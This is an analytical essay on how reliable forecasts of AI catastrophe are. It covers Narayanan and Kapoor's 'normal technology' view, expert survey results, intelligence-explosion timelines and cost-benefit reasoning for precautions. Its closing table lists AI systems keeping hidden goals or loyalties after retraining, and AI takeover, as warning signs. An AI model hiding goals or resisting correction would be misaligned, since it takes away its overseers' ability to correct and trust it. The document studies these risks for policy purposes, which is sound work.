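In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that putting a number on the risk makes speculation look like measurement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of similar houses, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count and no comparable laws of society, so they have to rely on their own judgment.

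A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is limited evidence that their forecasts of societal collapse are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 similar disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. About three should happen if the first forecaster is right, and probably none if the second is. Nobody can run this test on the end of civilisation, so the probabilities people give for it are weak evidence by themselves. They can still show how much people disagree and what would change their minds.

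A government that refuses to use such numbers still has to decide what to do, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were low enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late. They also avoid giving probabilities for their own prediction. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what they consider the median outcome, in which people and organisations keep control of AI. Someone could agree that this is the most likely future and still worry about a one-in-ten chance of a much worse one.

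### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but they expect it to matter as much as the industrial revolution did. They think its effects will arrive slowly because companies have to turn a new ability into a product, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators. They also call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes the future very different from the past. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it", arguing that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

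In September, Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads. He argued that delegating tasks to AI isn't the same as automating a whole process, that automating a process doesn't guarantee faster progress, and that faster progress isn't an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release new versions only moderately faster, and it's unclear whether their products have become better for users. Narayanan expects people to keep doing work that nobody can specify clearly enough to hand over, so they would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every well-defined task.

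METR's November assessment is evidence against one part of this, because it found faster progress at Anthropic as well as more automation. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, the kind Narayanan expects AI to take over. He also argues that true scientific progress could slow if everyone used similar models and had similar ideas, and that it becomes clear only in retrospect. Mathematics is a partial exception, since a solved problem counts as progress straight away.

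The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the disagreement is mainly about self-improvement. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, expected AI to enter a self-improving loop within two to ten years and eventually overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The two sides therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change if the loop doesn't take off. Narayanan's framework gives no assurance of gradual change if it does, and he says people could lose control if the loop fully closes.

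Slow adoption also protects people from some dangers more than others. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that their argument about jobs doesn't apply to misuse, because an attacker can use a new ability without reorganising a company first. For misuse, they rely on society's ability to strengthen its defences. So if AI is a normal technology, an economic shock is less likely, but a new disease or cyberattack may not be.

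### What forecasters expect

The best recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey, held in May and June, in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimate depended on how fast AI progressed before 2030.

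| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts consider speed dangerous. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. Some doubted that a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters would lead governments to act first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event.

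The question about catastrophe leaves out most of the chain of events, because a society could lose all its influence to AI, or stop agreeing on what is true, without anyone dying. Other questions are slightly more relevant. For example, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

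The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which 58% of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the public, 37% expected this and 39% expected people to get worse. Most experts therefore seem to reject the idea that AI will weaken people's judgment, though their answers may depend on what "better" means. Someone like Mr Truetemp, who gets the right answers from a device he doesn't understand, might count as having improved.

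The experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows. The people who build AI are often more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the experts' overall estimate of 2% by 2050 with 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and describes his figure as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Way Into AI reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%.

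The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which 22 participants from opposite sides tried to understand why they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, while in the 2026 survey a change from slow to rapid progress raised the median risk by 2100 only fivefold. The questions and the people were different, but the comparison suggests that the two groups disagreed about much more than the speed of AI progress.

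Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, and the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In the spring of 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage tasks of 3.1 hours.

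A single event that forecasters gave a 10% chance doesn't prove them wrong, since such events should happen one time in ten. Still, both results point in the same direction, which is a reason to expect faster progress than the experts' median forecasts imply. They don't show that experts underestimate the harm, because someone can be wrong about how soon AI will prove a theorem and still be right about how well hospitals will cope with a cyberattack.

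### Acting without proof

If an intelligence explosion happened as quickly as Chan and colleagues' model implies, governments would have to act before they were sure. In that model, the pace of progress slightly more than doubles in the first ten and a half months after full automation, and reaches ten times the original pace about six and a half months later. A parliament that waited for the doubling and then took a year to pass a law would be too late, because the pace would already have passed ten times the original.

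Acting early has costs as well, and a simple comparison shows when it makes sense. A precaution is worth taking if

f × p × L > c

Here p is the chance of disaster, L is the loss it would cause, f is the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes, and c is the precaution's cost. Suppose a precaution removes a tenth of the risk and the disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 1%, so the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration would accept it and the sceptics would refuse. If it cost a tenth as much, both groups should accept it. People can therefore agree on cheap precautions without agreeing on the probability of disaster.

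Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the size of the loss can mislead when the loss is enormous. If the end of humanity counts as an almost infinite loss, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify any expense, and governments would have to prepare for alien invasions too. Governments also need some evidence that a precaution works. Concentrating power in one government or company could reduce the risk of an AI takeover but make a coup easier.

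Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the downsides of drastic measures are easy to underestimate. They call a government's action "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections, and sometimes military force, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no similar bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months.

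The American government imposed a broad restriction on 12 June 2026, when it suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that it used an export-control order. Whatever danger the order prevented, it also cut off researchers and companies who had done nothing wrong. A false alarm that delayed AI research could do more harm. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so people whom those cures would have saved would die during the delay.

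Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, for example by strengthening the defences of organisations that attackers might target. Such measures are useful even if no intelligence explosion happens. The two also warn that governments that neglect this work may be forced into harsher, less effective measures. Resilience also has limits. Better cybersecurity wouldn't help much against a general who commanded an automated army, and it wouldn't restore the influence of workers nobody needed.

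Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures in advance and activating them only when evidence appears. Reporting rules are a good place to start, since they would be a small burden compared with a halt to research and would show whether anything stronger was necessary. Narayanan considers fully autonomous self-improvement a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing power a company uses. He quotes OpenAI as saying that this isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". Even people who disagree about the danger could therefore support a rule against AI self-improvement without human control.

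### What to watch for

Future observations could make each step more or less believable.

| | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | Progress keeps accelerating without more computing power or staff | AI does nearly all the research but the pace levels off |
| Lost influence | Governments replace most police, soldiers and officials with AI, and voters can't reverse it | People regularly overrule or replace AI systems without losing out to competitors |
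| Takeover | AI systems keep hidden goals or loyalties after retraining | Auditors reliably find the hidden loyalties that other researchers plant in test systems |
| Lost judgment | Experienced workers lose skills over years of using AI, or AI changes whole worldviews for good | Skills last, and political opponents accept the same fact-checks |
| Breakdown of order | One AI failure disrupts several essential services, and each repair takes longer | Services keep running when operators switch off their AI systems in drills |
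| Early unrest | Strikes and attacks spread among people whom AI hasn't yet harmed | Protests fade once governments deal with bills, noise and job losses |

Companies already have much of the information needed for the first row. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much research AI does, how fast software improves, and how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. The spending figures would help show whether r is above 1 and whether a shortage of computing power is holding research back. Existing laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify which figures companies must report. To address Narayanan's objections, the reports could also include a measure of whether the resulting products are better.

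For the later steps, Sienicki and Sienicki propose measuring narrower probabilities: how often people detect a dangerous action in time, how often they then stop it, and how often they restore a service after it fails. An electricity company could plant 100 faults in a copy of its control system. If staff noticed 80 in time and fixed 60 of those, they would have detected 80% of the faults and fixed 75% of the ones they detected. The company could repeat the test every year to see whether its staff were becoming too dependent on AI.

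A drill at one company can't show how a continent would cope if every company failed at once. It also can't show that a loss of control to AI systems would be permanent. Even if people had tried and failed for ten years to regain control, they might still succeed later.
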